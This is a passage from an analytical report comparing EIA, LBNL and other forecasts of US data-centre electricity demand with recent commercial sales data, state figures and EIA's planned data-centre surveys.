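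Two other choices push LBNL's central forecast upwards. It assigns all of the world's custom AI chips to the United States because it lacks data on where companies install them, although Google runs some of its own in Europe and Asia. It also does not account for any future shortage of grid power. The IEA expects shortages of electrical equipment and advanced chips to make the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely. It also expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

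EIA's approach in AEO2025 has the opposite weakness. It starts from a 2018 survey of buildings, when nearly all of the 16.3 million servers in US data centres were conventional by LBNL's count. A model that extends the use of floorspace from that baseline can do little to account for a new kind of server that draws about eight times as much power.

Forecasters who follow the industry closely have also underestimated demand. According to S&P Global, its research group 451 Research predicted in June 2025 that data centres would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of that year, but they needed 64.4 GW. Both figures include cryptocurrency mining.

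LBNL missed the start of the AI boom in its 2016 forecast. After several years of efficiency gains cancelling out the growth of computing, it expected data-centre electricity use to stay flat until 2020 if trends continued, and its other scenarios showed that use could fall. LBNL now estimates that use rose from about 60 TWh in 2016 to 76 TWh in 2018, and that from 2018 to 2020 it was higher than in any of the 2016 scenarios. The 2016 study used much the same method as the current forecasts, but the shipment trends it relied on did not capture the rise of AI.

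The same study also contained an error in the other direction. LBNL assumed that the power draw of the largest servers would grow at a fixed percentage rate for many years, which gave values far above those of any server shipped since. Extending a growth rate of 20% a year much beyond the orders and construction plans behind it risks the same error. EPRI stops at 2030 partly because demand after that will depend largely on projects that companies have yet to announce.

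## How is actual demand tracking?

Commercial electricity sales are growing faster than EIA expected when it released AEO2025, but the sales data do not show how much of the growth comes from computing. According to EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), commercial sales rose 2.9% in 2025, from 1,451 TWh to a preliminary 1,493 TWh. In the first half of 2026, sales were 3.3% higher than a year earlier. Before the pandemic, they were roughly flat, at 1,367 TWh in 2016 and 1,361 TWh in 2019.

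Commercial customers accounted for about half of the growth in total US electricity sales in 2025 and nearly all of the net growth in the first half of 2026, when residential sales fell slightly. Over the 12 months to June 2026, commercial customers bought 1,517 TWh and households bought 1,511 TWh.

EIA compiles these figures from utilities' records, and utilities do not all define commercial customers the same way. Some classify customers by line of business and others by how much electricity they use, so a utility may count a very large data centre as industrial. When a utility reclassifies customers, reported sales can also move from one sector to another without any change in electricity use.

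### EIA's short-term forecasts

The April 2025 STEO, published a few days before AEO2025, forecast total US consumption of 4,201 TWh in 2025 and commercial sales of 1,467 TWh. Reuters (2026) puts actual consumption at 4,195 TWh, so the forecast of the total was almost exact. This was partly luck, because errors in the sector forecasts offset each other. Commercial sales were 26 TWh higher than forecast, while residential sales were 12 TWh lower and industrial sales 17 TWh lower.

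Much of the error in projected commercial sales came from the starting point. In April 2025, EIA estimated 2024 commercial sales at 1,434 TWh, which it later revised to 1,451 TWh. The revision accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap, and the rest is due to sales growing faster than projected (2.9% instead of 2.3%). A revision of the same size to the preliminary 2025 figure would equal about 40% of a year's growth.

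EIA raised its forecast two months later. *Data Center Surge Drives Short-Term Energy Demand* (Cuthrell, 2025) reports that in the June 2025 STEO, EIA forecast that commercial use would grow 3% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, largely because of data centres. The table compares these rates with later ones from the trade publication Facilities Dive, for May 2026, and from Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), for October.

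| STEO edition | Commercial growth in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2.3% | 1.7% | – |
| June 2025 | 3% | 5% | – |
| May 2026 | – | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| October 2026 | 2.9% (preliminary outcome) | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The June 2025 revision was right about 2025 but now looks too high for 2026. EIA has revised its forecasts for 2026 both up and down by several percentage points, even though they covered at most the next 20 months.

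If the October growth rates are right, commercial sales will reach about 1,549 TWh in 2026 and 1,592 TWh in 2027. Sales would have to grow about 4% in the second half of 2026 to reach that year's figure. The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that power-sector generation will rise 2.7% in 2026, to a record of almost 4,390 TWh, and 1.2% in 2027. EIA attributes the 2026 increase to commercial demand and a hot summer.

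### Texas and the mid-Atlantic

EIA expected electricity demand to grow fastest in two regions where developers plan many data centres. EIA's *We expect rapid electricity demand growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic* (2025) forecasts that demand on the main Texas grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), will grow 7% in 2025 and 14% in 2026. It forecasts growth of 3% and then 4% for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Virginia. EIA uses the two grid operators' demand projections in its forecasts, so if the operators expect projects to open too soon, EIA's forecasts may also be too high. EIA cautioned that the opening dates were uncertain.

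Texas has since slowed growth by pausing new data-centre development. Governor Greg Abbott announced the pause, which stops new projects from connecting to the grid, on 3 August 2026. EIA lowered its Texas forecast slightly that month, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026). In September, EIA made a much larger cut, lowering its forecast of 2027 sales in Texas and three neighboring states from 829 TWh to 790 TWh and the region's forecast growth that year from 8.4% to 3.8%.

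That 39 TWh cut accounts for nearly all of the reduction in EIA's national forecast for 2027, which fell from 4,391 to 4,349 TWh. EIA still expected the region to contribute more to national growth than any other. If the pause lasts, slower sales growth in Texas will partly reflect a lack of grid connections, so it will be a poor guide to companies' demand for computing.

### Commercial sales and the AEO2025 path

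AEO2025's commercial path for 2025 and 2026 was probably close to the April 2025 STEO, or a slightly earlier edition, because of EIA's benchmarking. The April edition forecast commercial sales of 1,492 TWh in 2026, but actual sales reached that level in 2025. If sales grow at the October growth rates, they will be about 57 TWh above the April forecast in 2026, or about 40 TWh above it after correcting for the revised starting point.

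Sales are also well above AEO2025's long-run trend. The projection implies a commercial total of about 1,750 TWh in 2050, or average growth of only 0.7% a year from 2024. At that rate, sales would be about 1,472 TWh in 2026.

Electric vehicles make little difference to this comparison. The transportation category in EIA's sales data covers public transit, so electricity for charging cars at shops and offices is mostly counted as commercial sales, as it is in AEO2025. If the 1,750 TWh does exclude charging, adding an assumed 150 TWh for 2050 would raise average growth to 1.0% a year and the 2026 value to about 1,481 TWh, still almost 70 TWh less than EIA now expects for that year.

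Two years of faster growth could still be consistent with that average. The projection for computing alone is harder to reconcile with recent sales. At a constant growth rate, AEO2025's computing category adds only about 5 TWh in 2025, when commercial sales rose by 43 TWh. Even if cooling and other support used as much electricity as the computing itself, together they would account for less than a quarter of the increase. Either other commercial uses grew by more than 30 TWh that year, or computing grew much faster than projected.

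### From sales to computing

Which of these is right depends on how electricity use changed in the rest of the commercial sector. EIA's *U.S. electricity consumption is rising again* (2025) explains that for nearly two decades, efficiency improvements and a shift towards services offset the effects of a growing population and economy on electricity use. Subtracting LBNL's estimates of data-centre use from commercial sales gives a rough check for the years before the pandemic. If utilities counted all data centres as commercial, the rest of the sector used about 1,306 TWh in both 2016 and 2018.

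If everything else was also flat in 2025, data centres added the whole 43 TWh. But other commercial uses total roughly 1,260 TWh, so a small change in them would greatly alter this estimate. If they grew by 1%, data centres added only about 30 TWh. If efficiency reduced them by 1%, data centres added about 55 TWh. Other growth could have come from sources such as new floorspace, electric heating and vehicle charging, which the sales data do not separate.

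Weather explains part of the growth in some months. EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) notes that winter was colder in 2025 than in 2024, and commercial sales in January 2025 were 5.3% higher than a year earlier. Spring sales are a better measure of underlying growth because buildings need less heating and cooling. From March to May, commercial sales rose 2.5% in 2025 and 4.4% in 2026, while residential sales rose only 0.9% in the spring of 2026. Weather is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and underlying growth seems to have sped up.

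On-site generation has the opposite effect, because electricity that a data centre produces for itself never appears in sales. EIA reports it under "direct use", which also covers some power from neighbouring plants. Subtracting sales from total consumption gives direct use of about 135 TWh in 2024 and 137 TWh in 2025. Sales figures have therefore probably not missed much growth in data centres' own generation so far, although a decline in direct use by factories could be masking an increase at data centres.

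Electricity sales also slightly understate growth in commercial demand because they exclude the rooftop solar power that businesses use themselves. In April 2025, EIA expected small solar systems at commercial sites to generate 25 TWh that year, 3 TWh more than in 2024.

### How much do data centres use now?

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of three, partly because they cover different things. LBNL's 2026 forecast implies that data centres used about 235 TWh in 2025, or 5.6% of US electricity. Steady growth from LBNL's earlier estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 would put 2024 at about 200 TWh.

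The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, gives nearly 313 TWh for 2025 in its annual statistical review. Cryptocurrency mining could explain most of the difference from LBNL's figure, because LBNL excludes mining and EIA estimates that it used about 70 TWh in 2023. This assumes that the Energy Institute includes mining, which is a guess.

Some accounts instead put data centres at about 4.5% of US electricity, which would have been 189 TWh in 2025. That share is very close to LBNL's 4.4% for 2023, so it may be an old estimate applied to a later year. The industry is growing fast enough for two years to make a large difference.

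The lowest figure, roughly 82 TWh a year, comes from a Harvard-led study of 403 data centres, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026). Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes this as the electricity use of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that mostly serve cloud and AI companies. The figure therefore leaves out many smaller facilities and is not a national total.

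| Estimate | TWh a year | Share of US electricity use in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-led study | 82 | 2.0% | 403 data centres |
| EIA, AEO2026 | About 104 | 2.5% | Servers only, in 2025 |
| LBNL, implied by its forecast | About 235 | 5.6% | Whole data centres in 2025, without cryptocurrency mining |
| Energy Institute | Nearly 313 | 7.5% | Data centres in 2025; treatment of mining unclear |

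Differences in what EIA and LBNL count explain about two-thirds of the gap between their estimates. By LBNL's ratios, cooling and power losses make up about 70 TWh of its 235 TWh, and storage and networks perhaps another 20 TWh. That leaves about 145 TWh for servers, 40 TWh more than EIA's estimate. The two organizations therefore disagree about how much electricity servers already use, as well as how fast that use will grow.

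State figures can show the effect of data centres more directly. Fortune reports that data centres in Oregon went from about 3% of the state's electricity use to about 23% in a decade, and accounted for 96% of the growth in electricity sales since 2020. Oregon has an unusual concentration of data centres, so its figures are a poor guide to the national share.

### EIA's data-centre surveys

EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures electricity use at data centres. It has begun to collect its own data but has published no results that would settle the disagreement. In March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one data centre.

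In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey and promised a second round in at least three more states. The questions cover on-site generation, which would help fill the gap in the sales data.

On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data centre with at least one megawatt of IT capacity. Voltgrid News reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and plans to run the first survey in 2027, collecting data for 2026. This would be the first national count, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 would remain estimates. The proposal is open for comment until 26 January 2027 and does not make clear whether companies would have to respond. If the survey is voluntary, a few large operators could make the total much less reliable by declining.

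### EIA's record

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) finds that earlier editions of the outlook generally projected more total energy use than occurred. One cause is that the Reference case leaves out later laws and regulations, which tended to make cars, appliances and buildings more efficient. The 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards less energy-intensive business also reduced demand.

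If AEO2025 has underestimated electricity use for computing, that is a different kind of error, and the closer precedents are in energy supply. EIA underestimated the growth of shale gas, oil from similar rock formations, and wind and solar power. It underestimated the growth in oil production even in the cases where it assumed larger oil resources and faster technological progress.

In each of those industries, costs fell or technology improved faster than EIA had assumed. AEO2025's assumptions about computing could lead to the same error.
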